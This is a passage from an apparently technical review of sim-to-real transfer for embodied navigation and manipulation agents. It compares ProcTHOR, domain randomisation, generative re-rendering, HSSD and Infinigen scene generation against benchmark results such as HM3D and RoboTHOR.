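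In room rearrangement, the agent must restore a room to an earlier state by moving up to five objects or changing how far one of them is open. It learned by imitation in 2,500 houses of one or two rooms. Zero-shot, it succeeded in 3.8% of episodes, about half of EmbCLIP's 7.1%. Fine-tuning in AI2-iTHOR raised its success rate to 7.4%.

So familiar objects and a familiar renderer did not guarantee transfer, even in the easiest set. One possible reason is that small errors lower rearrangement scores sharply, because every object has to end up in the right state. An agent that handled each object correctly half the time, independently, would restore a room with five displaced objects in only about 3% of attempts. The switch from reinforcement learning to imitation could also matter, and the scores are not enough to separate the two effects.

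### Ordering the tests by how much changes

The navigation scores look more orderly when set beside what changes in each test.

| Test set | Renderer | Objects | Buildings | Goals | Zero-shot success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-iTHOR | Unity, as in training | from ProcTHOR's library | single rooms | all 16 | 75.7% |
| RoboTHOR | Unity | a library of 731 assets | small apartments with distinctive wall panels | 12, mostly small | 55.0% |
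| ArchitecTHOR | Unity | mostly from ProcTHOR's library | large houses built by hand | all 16 | 31.4% |
| HM3D | Habitat | real objects fused into scans | scanned buildings | 6, mostly furniture | 9.0% |

Taken alone, the top and bottom rows suggest that the agent relies on what is familiar and succeeds less often with each unfamiliar element. AI2-iTHOR has the same renderer and objects as the training houses, but each scene is a single room, and the agent's success rate drops only a little. HM3D changes everything, including the simulator, and the agent nearly always fails. *AERR-Nav* (2026) counts more than one floor in about 65% of HM3D's scenes, whereas every training house has only one.

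The middle rows fit less well. ArchitecTHOR shares most of its objects with the training houses, while RoboTHOR has its own very specific textures, yet the agent did much better in RoboTHOR. Counting changes can still put the four sets in order, but only if we decide beforehand to give large houses more weight than unfamiliar walls.

Ranking the three artist-designed sets by house size alone would give the same order. In a single room, the agent can often find the goal by turning around. EmbCLIP, which trained in AI2-iTHOR, scored 68.4% there and 18.5% in ArchitecTHOR, a drop of about 50 points between two sets with the same renderer and largely the same objects. The ProcTHOR agent, which trained in houses of up to ten rooms, dropped 44 points between the same two sets.

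The ArchitecTHOR score is also less certain than it looks, because only five of the ten houses are for testing. Running more episodes in those five reduces the noise within each house, but not the chance that the five are unusually hard or easy. If success rates differed between houses with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over five would still typically be off by $10/\sqrt{5}$, or about 4.5 points.

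The goal lists and success rules also change between tests, so the scores in the last column do not all measure the same thing. Khanna and colleagues removed much of this confusion for HM3D by training and testing their agent entirely in Habitat, with the same robot, six goals and success rule throughout. Its score still fell from 80.7% in unseen ProcTHOR houses to 12.5% in HM3D. Changes in simulator, goal list or success rule therefore cannot explain most of the drop, which leaves the scenes themselves as the remaining explanation.

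### What shared assets contribute

Khanna and colleagues attribute the fairly good transfer between AI2-iTHOR and ProcTHOR to shared assets, and their scores give this some support. Their ProcTHOR agent succeeded in 67.0% of AI2-iTHOR episodes, while an agent trained in HSSD, which has its own object models, succeeded in 27.5%. In the opposite direction, an agent trained in only 64 single-room AI2-iTHOR scenes reached 29.8% in ProcTHOR houses, about three times the HSSD agent's 9.6%.

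Deitke and colleagues divided their assets into training, validation and test groups, and ArchitecTHOR follows the same division. Sharing a library therefore does not mean the agent had seen every test object before. The test scenes still resemble the training scenes because they use similar 3D models and the same renderer.

AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR also have a second tie to the training houses, through the placement of small objects. For each type of object and each type of furniture, the team counted how often the object stood on that furniture in the hand-made rooms of these two sets, and divided by the number of such pieces of furniture. The generator starts from this share, $p_{\text{spawn}}$, and tries to place the object with probability

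$$p = p_{\text{spawn}} + b_{\text{house}} + b_{\text{furniture}} + b_{\text{object}}$$

where $b_{\text{house}}$ varies between −0.3 and 0.1 to make some houses tidier than others, and the other two terms are adjustments that the team set by eye. Suppose that 30 of 120 countertops in the hand-made rooms have a mug on them, so that $p_{\text{spawn}}$ is 0.25. In a fairly tidy house with $b_{\text{house}} = -0.1$, with the standard 0.2 for a countertop and no adjustment for mugs, the generator tries to place a mug with probability 0.35.

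The training houses therefore contained information about where mugs and alarm clocks are placed in two of the four test sets. The tests still count as zero-shot, but RoboTHOR's goals are mostly small objects like these, so the agent had better information about where to look there than in HM3D.

The ArchitecTHOR results limit how much of the agent's drop in success we can attribute to unfamiliar assets. ArchitecTHOR has most of the same objects as the training scenes, yet the agent still failed in more than two thirds of its episodes there.

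### The "Large" variant

For the Habitat challenge, Deitke and colleagues trained a second agent, "ProcTHOR+Large", which differed from the first in five ways. It raised zero-shot success on HM3D from 9.0% to 13.2%.

| | Standard agent | "Large" agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training houses | 1 to 10 rooms | 4 to 10 rooms |
| Goal categories in training | 16 | HM3D's 6 |
| Visual encoder | CLIP, ResNet-50 | CLIP, larger ResNet-50x16 |
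| Memory between steps | 512 numbers | 1,024 numbers |
| Image size in pixels | 224 × 224 | 512 × 384 |
| HM3D, zero-shot | 9.0% (0.055) | 13.2% (0.077) |
| HM3D, fine-tuned | 53.0% (0.270) | 54.4% (0.318) |

Each change could plausibly have helped. Larger houses give the agent practice in long searches. The larger images have almost four times as many pixels, so a chair across a room is easier to make out. The shorter goal list focuses training on the objects used as goals in HM3D. The standard agent's training episodes were spread fairly evenly over 16 goals, so only about three in eight involved those objects.

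The team trained agents with two of the 32 possible combinations of the five changes, so the 4.2-point gain cannot be attributed to any one change. The gain is therefore not evidence that training houses should be larger.

Khanna and colleagues' agent reached 12.5% on HM3D with the smaller encoder, 224 × 224 images and ordinary ProcTHOR-10K houses. Of the five changes, it clearly shared only the six-goal list with the Large agent. This is weak evidence that the goal list matters, because Khanna and colleagues' agent also received its position and heading and trained in Habitat. Its score does show that an agent can reach about 13% without larger houses or sharper images.

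Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the difference in success rate between the two ProcTHOR agents, but the Large one took shorter routes and had the best SPL in the 2022 challenge. The Habitat-Web agent succeeded more often, in 60% of episodes, according to the workshop review by Deitke and colleagues.

### Where the agent goes wrong

A 9% success rate could mean that the agent never reaches the bedroom, or that it stands in front of the bed and fails to recognise it. These failures would need different fixes.

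Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average route efficiency in successful episodes. On HM3D this was 0.61 zero-shot and 0.51 after fine-tuning, so the few zero-shot successes came by fairly direct routes, and fine-tuning added many that took longer detours. This is what one would expect if the zero-shot agent succeeded mainly when the goal was close by or visible early on, although only a breakdown by starting distance could confirm it. On RoboTHOR the zero-shot figure was 0.43, so the agent wandered a good deal before finding its targets.

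Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, examined failures directly, but only in ProcTHOR houses. They studied a more recent ProcTHOR-trained policy that succeeded in 82.1% of 1,550 episodes. They measured properties of each episode, such as the number of doors on the route, and used a language model to compare 15 successes with 15 failures and propose features that might predict failure. They kept a feature only if success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points between the third of episodes with the lowest values and the third with the highest, and if the same pattern appeared in held-out episodes.

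Success varied most with how much of the goal's room had a clear view of the goal, with a 28.5-point difference between the extremes. In rooms where the goal was hard to see, success also differed by 22.5 points depending on whether the goal was visible from a doorway. Further training on hard-to-see cases helped most with bowls, laptops and alarm clocks.

None of those objects is a goal in HM3D. If small, hidden targets were the agent's main problem everywhere, HM3D's beds and sofas should have been easier to find. The collapse there probably has some other cause, which can't be identified from failures in ProcTHOR houses.

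### HM3D scores since 2022

Few recent papers test the same kind of agent on HM3D after training it only in generated scenes. The closest match is *EnvDreamer* (Swain, Han and Torralba, 2026), which trained an agent on colour images alone in 20,000 indoor scenes that language models designed in Unreal Engine 5. The agent's zero-shot scores were 76.9% on AI2-iTHOR, 56.8% on RoboTHOR, 32.9% on ArchitecTHOR and 9.7% on HM3D. Each is within two points of the corresponding 2022 score, despite a different engine, a different way of designing rooms and twice as many scenes.

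Taken at face value, this suggests that the 2022 fall was not specific to ProcTHOR. It would also weaken the case for shared assets, unless EnvDreamer's library overlaps with ProcTHOR's, since the agent did just as well on AI2-iTHOR. But the paper's main comparison lists 9.8% on HM3D for an agent described as fine-tuned there, barely more than the zero-shot score. The ProcTHOR figures beside it, also labelled as fine-tuned, match the 2022 zero-shot scores on HM3D, RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, so the labels have probably been mixed up. In any case, a fine-tuned ProcTHOR agent reached 53.0% on HM3D in 2022, so this comparison does not show that EnvDreamer's scenes are better for pretraining.

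A different kind of agent scored much higher. Liu and colleagues trained a search policy for 2 million steps in houses from their own generator, and it averaged 35.3% in 36 HM3D homes. The policy chooses where to look on a map of objects labelled by a detector trained on photographs. The same system scored 29.7% with an untrained search policy, so training in the generated houses added 5.6 points. Most of the remaining score depends on parts that did not have to transfer from generated scenes to scans.

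HM3D scores also come from more than one test. *RTNav* (2026) lists 2,000 episodes and a success distance of 0.10 m for version 1 of the benchmark, and 1,000 episodes and 0.20 m for version 2. *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) gives a success distance of 1.0 m for version 1, apparently because it measures to the object rather than to the nearest valid viewpoint. Liu and colleagues also accept a stop within 1 m of the object. Gaps of a few points between papers may therefore mean little, but the gap between 9% and 35% is too large to be explained by these differences.

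Zhang and colleagues give no HM3D score for their ProcTHOR-trained policy, but they give scores for two other agents in both kinds of scene. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose vision-language model from Google that they had not trained for navigation, succeeded in 57.9% of 300 HM3D episodes and 41.0% of 300 ProcTHOR episodes. Uni-NaVid, an agent trained on HM3D, scored 69.2% in HM3D and 51.6% in ProcTHOR. Both agents did worse in the generated houses, although the mix of goals may differ between the two tests. Scans of real homes are evidently not harder for every agent, and an agent can succeed in them more than half the time without having trained in them.

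## The view that wide random variation is enough

Domain randomisation tries to close the gap by varying the training scenes so much that a scanned home is just one more variation. In each episode the simulator randomly sets properties such as lighting, textures, camera position or furniture, so the policy cannot depend on any one setting.

There is a good case for wide random variation, because nobody knows in advance what a customer's living room will look like, and a simulator tuned to match one room matches only that room. If the sofa changes colour in every episode, the policy can't use colour to find sofas and has to rely on something more stable, such as shape. The images need not be realistic, and a program can keep producing new variations. The early experiments support the idea better than one might expect.

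### A drone, a table and a collection of houses

Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, taught a drone to fly along corridors without hitting anything, using only rendered images. They modelled twelve corridor layouts by hand and trained in nine of them. The simulator chose wall textures at random from materials such as wood, metal, carpet, stone and glass, placed and aimed the lights at random, and varied the furniture and the camera's height and direction. The images were far from photorealistic.

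The drone then flew in two university buildings in Berkeley. It collided 6 times over about 164 m in the first, and 4 times over about 55 m in the second, which had narrower corridors and glossy blank walls. A simpler network, trained only to detect free space within a metre, collided 13 and 7 times over nearly the same distances. Both networks had trained on random corridors, so this comparison supports the team's learning algorithm but doesn't test the effect of randomisation.

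Sadeghi and Levine did test randomisation in another experiment. They trained four copies of the free-space network on different images and tested them on 620 real images, with depth measurements, from the two buildings. One copy trained on three corridors with fixed textures and lights, another on nine such corridors, and a third on a textured 3D scan of a real corridor. The fourth trained on the nine corridors with random textures and lights. It was clearly the most accurate, even though the third copy's scan came from one of the test buildings.

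In flight, the drone also had mixed results with features it had not seen in training. It followed a staircase upwards until it reached its altitude limit, but it crashed into a reflective glass door.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested the method on a task that needs precision, locating an object on a table from one webcam image. For each training image they randomised:

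- the number and shape of distracting objects on the table, from none to ten
- the position and texture of every object on the table
- the textures of the table, floor, background and robot
- the number, position, direction and shininess of the lights
- the camera's position, angle and field of view
- the noise added to the image

The textures were solid fills, gradients and chequerboards in random colours. The detectors still located eight kinds of geometric block in real images with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the best detectors picked up the right block in 38 of 40 attempts.

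The team then removed each kind of variation in turn. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 distinct sets of textures. Leaving distracting objects out of training raised the error on real images that contained them from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Keeping the camera fixed had a smaller effect, and removing the noise had hardly any. Variation helped most when it covered something that differed in the test.

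Wu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment*, extended the idea from colours to whole buildings. They built a simulator, House3D, from 45,622 human-designed houses and asked an agent to find a type of room, such as the kitchen. They varied the image colours, trained the agent on many kinds of goal at once, and increased the number of training houses from 20 to 200. With all three kinds of variation, the agent succeeded in 35.8% of episodes in 50 unseen houses, against 25.7% for a baseline. The unseen houses came from the same collection as the training houses and used the same renderer and object library, so the result shows a gain on new layouts but doesn't test transfer between scene sets.

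### The objective

Training under domain randomisation looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected return over random simulator settings:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi}\big[r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T\big]\Big]$$

Here $\xi$ is one complete setting of the simulator, meaning a house with its lights, textures and camera. $P$ is the distribution the program draws settings from, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The inner average is over the chance events within one setting, and the outer average is over the settings.

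Averaging rewards over varied training houses can favor a policy that does worse in the target homes. Suppose half the training houses are bright and half are dim. Policy A earns 9 points in bright houses and 1 in dim ones, while policy B earns 6 in both. B has the higher average, 6 to A's 5, so training selects B, even if every target home is bright and A would do better there.

Memory can recover some of this loss. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that policies for randomised simulators often have a recurrent network. Such a policy can detect in its first few steps that a house is dim, then act like a policy trained only in dim houses. The paper also describes how engineers usually tune the simulator until it is roughly right before varying it around that point, so that the random settings can cover the real one. In practice, then, the method has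 rarely relied on variation alone.

### What coverage guarantees

The claim that the target is one more variation can be made exact. Let $P(s)$ be the probability that training produces scene $s$, let $Q(s)$ be the probability of that scene in the target set, and let $f(s)$ be the chance that the trained policy fails in it. The overall failure rates are $F_P$ in training scenes and $F_Q$ in target scenes. Multiplying and dividing by $P(s)$ gives

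$$F_Q=\sum_s Q(s)f(s)=\sum_s \frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}\,P(s)f(s)\;\le\; C\sum_s P(s)f(s)=C\,F_P,\qquad C=\max_s\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}$$

A policy's failure rate on target scenes is at most $C$ times its failure rate in training, where $C$ is the largest ratio of any scene's probability in the target distribution to its probability in the training distribution. If $C$ is 1.5 and the policy fails in 10% of training scenes, it fails in at most 15% of target scenes.

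With $C$ at 100, the bound on the same policy's failure rate in target scenes is 1,000%, which is uninformative. To guarantee 90% success in target scenes, the policy would have to fail in less than 0.1% of training scenes, and no ObjectNav agent has a failure rate near that low. The agent that Khanna and colleagues trained in ProcTHOR houses failed in 19.3% of episodes in unseen houses of the same kind, so its bound exceeds 100% once $C$ is above about 5.

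If the target contains a scene that training never produces, $P(s)$ is 0 for that scene and $C$ is infinite. One missing feature is enough. ProcTHOR never generates a second floor or a sofa with a hole in it, so the ratio is infinite for every HM3D building that has either, however many houses ProcTHOR generates.

Widening the variation also raises $C$ for any particular target. Suppose every target home has white walls. Wall colour contributes a factor of 2 if half the training houses have white walls, but a factor of 100 if training chooses evenly among 100 colours. Factors multiply when properties vary independently, so five properties with a factor of 3 each give 243.

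The bound describes the worst case, where the policy fails only on the scenes that are most overrepresented in the target set. Suppose that 1% of training houses have a long corridor and the agent fails in all of those and nowhere else. Its failure rate is 1% in training and 100% in a target set where every house has a long corridor. Policies usually do better than this, and they can succeed even when $C$ is infinite. For example, the drone followed a staircase although it had never seen one before.

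The better argument for randomisation is that it can teach the network to ignore differences that don't matter for the task. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes each image as $o(x,e)$, where $x$ is what matters for the task, such as an object's position, and $e$ is what does not, such as its texture. The simulator draws the two independently. If the right answer depends only on $x$, training over many values of $e$ pushes the network to ignore $e$. Once it does, $f$ depends only on $x$, and $C$ becomes the largest ratio of $Q(x)$ to $P(x)$. Texture then no longer affects $C$, even for textures that never occurred in training, provided that the network ignores those too. It seems largely to have done so for blocks on a table, since real blocks and tables do not look like random chequerboards.

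Wide random variation is harder to apply to searching a house, because much of what differs between homes is useful information. A toilet is usually in a bathroom, and an agent that knows this travels much less. Deitke and colleagues expected a much harder search and longer episodes if toilets could appear anywhere. Randomising the toilet's position would teach the policy to ignore a clue it needs. A house generator therefore has to vary the rooms while keeping the regularities that make search possible, and its designers have to decide which regularities those are.

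### How ProcTHOR generates a house

ProcTHOR makes these decisions through a long series of random draws. The steps below follow Deitke and colleagues' description, using a four-room house as an example.

The program first picks one of 16 hand-written room specifications. The one for this house is a tree with two branches, a bedroom and bathroom on one and a kitchen and living room on the other. Rooms on the same branch must connect, and so must the two branches. Each room's weight sets its approximate share of the space. A bedroom with a weight of 3 and a bathroom with a weight of 2 take up roughly 60% and 40% of their branch.

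The program next makes the outline of the house, starting with a rectangle. If the house has $n$ rooms, the rectangle's length and width are random whole numbers between $3\sqrt{n}-1.5$ and $3\sqrt{n}+1.5$, so 5, 6 or 7 for four rooms. The program then cuts small rectangles out of the corners to make the shape less regular. The number of cuts ranges from 0 to 10 and tends to rise with the number of rooms, averaging about 2.5 for a four-room house.

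The program then divides the outline recursively, first into a zone for each branch of the tree and then into single rooms. It enlarges the whole plan by a random factor between 1.6 and 2.2, so a side of 6 units becomes 9.6 to 13.2 m. The team set the upper limit by eye, because larger factors often left too much empty floor.

Two rooms can connect through a door, through an open frame, or by having no wall between them. The program allows open frames and missing walls only between a kitchen and a living room, because a bathroom in full view of another room would be unrealistic. Between a kitchen and a living room, each of these two options has a probability of 0.375. The program places the door at a random point along the shared wall and chooses at random which way it opens.

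The ceiling is between 2.5 and 7 m high and averages about 3.3 m. The program also draws the lamps and the sky described earlier.

The program furnishes one room at a time. Each type of object has a weight from 0 to 3 for each type of room, so a fridge never appears in a bathroom and a bed nearly always appears in a bedroom. The program divides the free floor into rectangles, chooses the largest 80% of the time, and places a piece that fits there. Pieces in corners or along the edge stand with their backs to the wall. The program then removes the occupied area from the free floor, with a margin so that the robot can get past, and repeats the process. It makes seven attempts in most rooms.

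The program places some furniture in groups, such as a dining table with chairs, a bed with pillows, or a sofa and armchair facing a television. The team defined 18 groups, and the program fills each with random pieces from the library, which allows nearly 20 million combinations. If two pieces overlap, the program draws again.

The program then places windows, paintings and televisions on the walls. It tries to hang a television in 40% of bedrooms that don't have one yet, so ProcTHOR agents see televisions outside living rooms. It places small objects next, using frequencies from hand-made rooms. It tries up to five poses for each mug or book and skips the object if none fits.

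Each room has an even chance of walls painted in one of 40 colours or covered with one of 122 textures, and its floor uses one of 55 materials. In 35% of houses all rooms share one wall material, and in 15% they share one floor material. During training, the simulator also shuffles object materials within each category in 80% of episodes, so an apple can take on another apple's material but never an orange's. Laptops may be open or closed, beds tidy or untidy, and lamps on or off.

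Finally, a checking program walks a simulated robot over a grid with 0.25 m spacing. If any room has fewer than five reachable points, the generator discards the house and makes another from the same specification. Deitke and colleagues estimate that the 16 specifications alone can produce over 100 billion layouts, though the number of distinct objects stays at 1,633.

### What it never varies

Every ProcTHOR house has one storey and a single ceiling height. The standard houses have only four kinds of room, with no halls, studies or laundry rooms, although the team shows that the generator can also produce offices and classrooms. Walls meet at right angles, and the generator rotates furniture only in steps of 90 degrees. The per-episode shuffle does not change walls, floors or ceilings. The objects are all complete, clean models, and a single game engine renders them.

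Several of these limits are deliberate. Deitke and colleagues restricted the paint to popular colours to avoid bright green walls, whereas Tobin and colleagues gave their objects colours that did not have to be realistic. ProcTHOR therefore tests a cautious version of the randomisation view, in which homes vary within the range of what looks normal.

A defender of the view can fairly attribute the agent's 9.0% on HM3D to too little variation in training. The generator did not vary the number of floors, the sharpness of the mesh or the quality of the textures, so the agent could not be expected to treat scans as one more variation. But the same explanation could be given for any failure. Testing it requires naming the missing property, adding it to the generator and checking whether the score rises. Tobin and colleagues did this with textures and distracting objects and found an improvement.

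The ProcTHOR experiments include one rough test of this kind. Deitke and colleagues also trained an agent in the same 10,000 houses without shuffling the objects' materials. Its zero-shot success was 64.9% on AI2-iTHOR and 44.5% on RoboTHOR, both about 10 points below the main agent. It was about 4 points lower than the main agent on ArchitecTHOR and slightly higher on HM3D, at 9.7%. The two agents also trained for different lengths of time, so shuffling may not explain all of the gains. Still, the results suggest that random materials helped in scenes with the same renderer and similar objects, but not in scans.

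### Whether variation slows learning

An agent that faces a new house, new materials and new light in every episode has more to learn than one that practises in a single flat. Díez and Aznar review the problem in *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026). The standard method draws settings uniformly from a fixed range, and its policies tend to do worse on the target than policies from adaptive methods. One adaptive method starts with easy settings and makes them harder as the agent improves. Another trains more on the settings where the current policy performs worst.

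Both approaches change the order of the variation but keep its range, so they are compatible with the randomisation view. Another reply is that simulation is fast. With eight graphics cards, ProcTHOR renders about 3,200 images a second in large houses and 8,600 in small ones. At those speeds, rendering the main agent's 423 million training images takes between 14 and 37 hours, not counting the time the network needs to learn from them.

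Variety also may not always require more data. Tobin and colleagues found that 10,000 images sharing 1,000 sets of textures gave about the same accuracy as 1,000 images, so adding images without adding textures helped little.

A more recent reply is to replace trial and error with imitation. *NavOL* (Wei, Gu and Zhang, 2026) trains a policy in simulated rooms to copy a planner that has the full map and computes the best path from wherever the robot is. This removes the need to design a reward. In training, the robot follows its own choice 80% of the time and the planner's choice otherwise, so it also learns how to recover from its own mistakes. The team used 50 furnished scenes from the 3D-FRONT collection and varied the start, the goal, the lighting, the camera's pose, and the robot's height, width and initial heading. Eight graphics cards produced over 2,000 trajectories an hour, averaging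 more than 400 steps each, for a total of more than 800,000 supervised steps an hour.

NavOL outperformed its competitors in simulation, including on eight held-out scenes with 100 routes each, and in trials on real robots. This supports randomisation as a way of teaching robots to move, but gives much less support for using it to teach them to find objects, because the benchmark gives the robot a position to reach, so it never has to recognise a sofa or guess which room has one. The policy also started from an existing navigation model and used depth images, which differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do.

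### Randomisation at scale on real robot arms

The best recent evidence for the view comes from tabletop manipulation. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators, describes 1.7 million simulated demonstrations that scripted planners produced in indoor scenes drawn from a pool of more than 200,000. The simulator varied the number, position, type, strength and colour of the lights, the surface materials, and physical properties such as friction and joint damping. It also varied the cameras and starting poses, and added noise to the robot's movements.

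The resulting policy, MolmoBot, trained on no data from physical robots, yet it succeeded in 79.2% of 120 pick-and-place trials with a real arm in four real settings. The strongest competing policy, π0.5, had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data and succeeded in 39.2%. Because the two policies have different architectures, the team also trained a copy of the older π0 architecture on the simulated data alone. That copy reached 46.5% and easily beat the original π0, which had trained on real data, so the simulated data explains at least part of MolmoBot's lead.

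It is less clear how much of the transfer comes from randomisation, because none of the team's reported data experiments turns it off. The experiments vary the amount and kind of data for a simple picking task. More demonstrations improved results on the real robot. More types of object improved results in simulation, but the gains on the real robot soon levelled off. Spreading 50,000 demonstrations over more environments made little difference in simulation or on the real robot. If the policy transferred because training had covered every sort of background, more environments ought to have helped.

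The MolmoBot team suspects that some of the robot's tolerance for new rooms and light may come from its pretrained image encoder. The encoder had learned from real pictures and stayed frozen during training, so the simulator may have had less variation to cover. The drone and the block detector are cleaner tests of random variation, since neither trained on real images from its task and many of the best block detectors started from random weights.

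MolmoBot did less well on doors. In 9 trials on real doors, a specialist version grasped the handle in 4 and opened the door in 2, though hardware faults interfered. Opening a door requires precise contact and coordinated movement of the whole robot. Nine trials are too few to tell whether the simulator, the policy or the hardware was the main cause of the failures.

### Randomised simulation against generated images

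Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *DemoFoundry*, compared domain randomisation directly with a method they call generative rendering. Their system runs a task in a physics simulator, and a video model then redraws the simulator's plain images as photorealistic video with the same movements. Changing the text prompt changes the appearance, such as the colour of a bottle or of the lighting.

In the test, a real two-armed robot had to place an object in a tray. One policy was trained on simulated images with randomised materials, backgrounds and lights, and the other on redrawn video with prompted variations. Both used the same model, π0.5. The team then changed one thing about the real scene at a time and ran 30 trials for each change, with the objects in new positions every time.

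| Change to the real scene | Successes with randomised simulation (of 30) | Successes with generative re-rendering (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Green bottle | 5 | 21 |
| Different background colour | 10 | 22 |
| Altered lighting | 2 | 18 |

The gaps are far too large to be due to chance. They also count against the idea that the target only has to look like one more variation, because both training sets included all three changes. The policy had seen a green bottle in the randomised simulator, but with simulated highlights and shadows. Varying a property in training evidently does not guarantee that the real camera image falls within the range of the training images.

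Much of the difference also existed before anyone changed the scene. In the team's main comparison, π0.5 placed the can in the tray in 11 of 30 trials after training on plain simulated images and in 22 of 30 after training on the redrawn ones. Each policy learned from 50 demonstrations of the same movements, so only the images differed.

Sadeghi and Levine found earlier that unrealistic corridors beat a realistic scan, but the scan showed a single place under a single set of lights, so it was realistic without being varied. The re-rendered videos were both realistic and varied. The two experiments are compatible if variation matters more than realism when a training set has only one of them, and realism adds a good deal once the variation is there.

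Supporters of wide random variation can reply that DemoFoundry may have tested only a narrow form of it. Wang and colleagues configured the randomised materials, colours and lights by hand, and their main comparison used 50 demonstrations per task. They did not test thousands of random textures, although Tobin and colleagues had found that accuracy collapses with fewer. By contrast, MolmoBot learned from 1.7 million demonstrations across a huge range of scenes and did well on a real table without any redrawn images.

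## The view that training scenes should resemble real homes

Critics of wide random variation argue that scattering furniture at random produces mostly rooms that nobody would live in. An agent that practises in such rooms learns little about homes and never finds out, for example, which room is likely to hold the television. Khanna and colleagues therefore want training scenes to match real homes both in how they look and in which objects occur together.

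In an example with invented numbers, an agent looking for a television starts 5 m from both the living room and the bedroom, and trying the wrong room first adds 10 m. In 80% of real homes, the only television is in the living room. An agent that has learned this tries the living room first and travels 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 m on average. An agent trained in houses where the television is equally likely to be in either room has no preference and travels 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 m on average.

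Random placement can also make rooms less useful for navigation training. Liu and colleagues moved the floor furniture in rooms from their generator, SceneBloom, to random positions, ruling out only overlaps and pieces that stuck out of the room. In 36.8% of the shuffled rooms, the furniture cut the floor into areas that a robot could not pass between, compared with 0.9% of the originals. An episode in such a room has to start and end in the same area, so the agent gets less practice at long searches.

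ProcTHOR follows placement rules, so it does not go this far, but its nearly random ranking of object pairs suggests that hand-written rules still produce rooms very different from those in real homes. The practical problem is how to get many believable rooms.

### Copying real houses

The most direct way to make training scenes resemble real homes is to have people copy real houses, as estate agents did for most of HSSD-200. Professional 3D artists modelled the furniture. Khanna and colleagues then converted these designs into scenes that a simulator could use.

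Floorplanner exports a whole house as a single 3D file. The team split each file into the building and its separate objects, then merged duplicates into one shared library of models. Some models contained several objects, such as a dining table with its chairs, plates and cutlery. Four graduate students found 1,791 of these and split 1,662 into separate objects. Software grouped the connected pieces of each mesh, and the students marked which pieces belonged to which object, producing 11,153 parts.

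Every object also needed a consistent top and front. Most already had them, but the students rotated 2,883 models by hand. To label the objects, the team matched Floorplanner's tags to WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, and added entries for missing items such as wall lamps. The students checked and corrected the labels, and recorded the type of room where each object is usually found.

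Finally, the team simplified the meshes. Together with the 256-pixel limit on textures, this made the files 12.4 times smaller and cut graphics memory use by a similar share, but it also made the scenes somewhat less realistic. If a 256-pixel texture stretches across a 2 m sofa, each pixel covers about 8 mm, so the weave of the fabric disappears.

Compressing ProcTHOR's houses in the same way made Habitat only about 3% faster in small houses and 18% faster in large ones on eight graphics cards. Moving the uncompressed houses from AI2-THOR to Habitat had already made simulation roughly 7 to 12 times faster. Compression probably helped mainly by saving memory, since the uncompressed large houses had to run with fewer parallel copies of the simulator. Sharper textures may therefore be practical on cards with more memory.

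The harder limit is the number of houses. Only 122 of HSSD's 211 houses were used for ObjectNav training. 3D-FRONT, another designed collection, has thousands of homes, but some of the original furniture models could not be released. An algorithm substituted others, leaving kitchens and bathrooms empty and some pieces passing through each other. Despite HSSD's small size, agents trained on it did better in scans than agents trained in 10,000 ProcTHOR houses.

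### Writing better rules

A program can also follow much richer rules than ProcTHOR's. *Infinigen Indoors* (Raistrick, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses no stored models. It has 79 object generators and 30 material generators, each a small program with random settings. The chair generator varies the depth and curve of the seat, the tilt of the legs, the shape of the back and whether there are arms. It can produce an unlimited number of different chairs, but they are all variations on designs that the programmers thought of.

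The program generates houses with up to three floors, joined by staircases, and includes the hallways, closets and garages that ProcTHOR's standard houses lack. It starts with a living room and adds other rooms with fixed probabilities. On the ground floor, for example, a living room leads to a dining room 80% of the time, and a dining room always leads to a kitchen. The program rejects plans that fail its test for bathroom privacy, then shifts walls to reduce a penalty for features such as narrow passages and long detours from the entrance.

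Furniture placement follows the same idea. The user writes constraints, such as four chairs in every dining room, and preferences, such as sofas that face the television. The set for homes has about a hundred of these. A solver starts with an empty room and tries random changes: adding a piece, removing one, moving it, or replacing it with one of another size. It works through large, then medium, then small objects. If $l(s)$ is the penalty for the current arrangement and $l(s')$ the penalty for the proposed one, the solver accepts the change with probability

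$$p=\min\left[\exp\left(\frac{l(s)-l(s')}{\tau}\right),\,1\right]$$

The temperature $\tau$ falls from 0.25 to 0.001 during the search. The solver always accepts a change that lowers the penalty. It accepts a change that raises the penalty by 0.1 with a probability of 67% at the start, but only about 0.005% once the temperature has fallen to 0.01. The solver can therefore back out of a bad arrangement early on, but later it only makes refinements.

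In tests on 20 scenes, this search took an average of 38 minutes per scene for about 29 objects. At that rate, a single solver would need about 264 days to make 10,000 scenes, while ProcTHOR made 10,000 houses in about an hour.

Rendering also takes a lot of computation. The materials exist only as programs in Blender, a 3D graphics package, so an export tool has to convert them to ordinary textures before a simulator can load them. One high-end graphics card draws 60 images a second in Unreal Engine, or 50 in the robot simulator Isaac Sim with physics switched on. At 60 a second, rendering the 423 million images used to train the main ProcTHOR agent would take 82 days. Those speeds are for viewing one scene, and a set-up built for training might be faster.

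Infinigen's rooms look more believable than ProcTHOR's. Raistrick and colleagues showed paid raters pairs of images, and the raters found ProcTHOR's more realistic only about 11% of the time. Each system used its own renderer, so lighting may have influenced the raters. When asked to judge only the furniture arrangement, they preferred ProcTHOR's less than 6% of the time.

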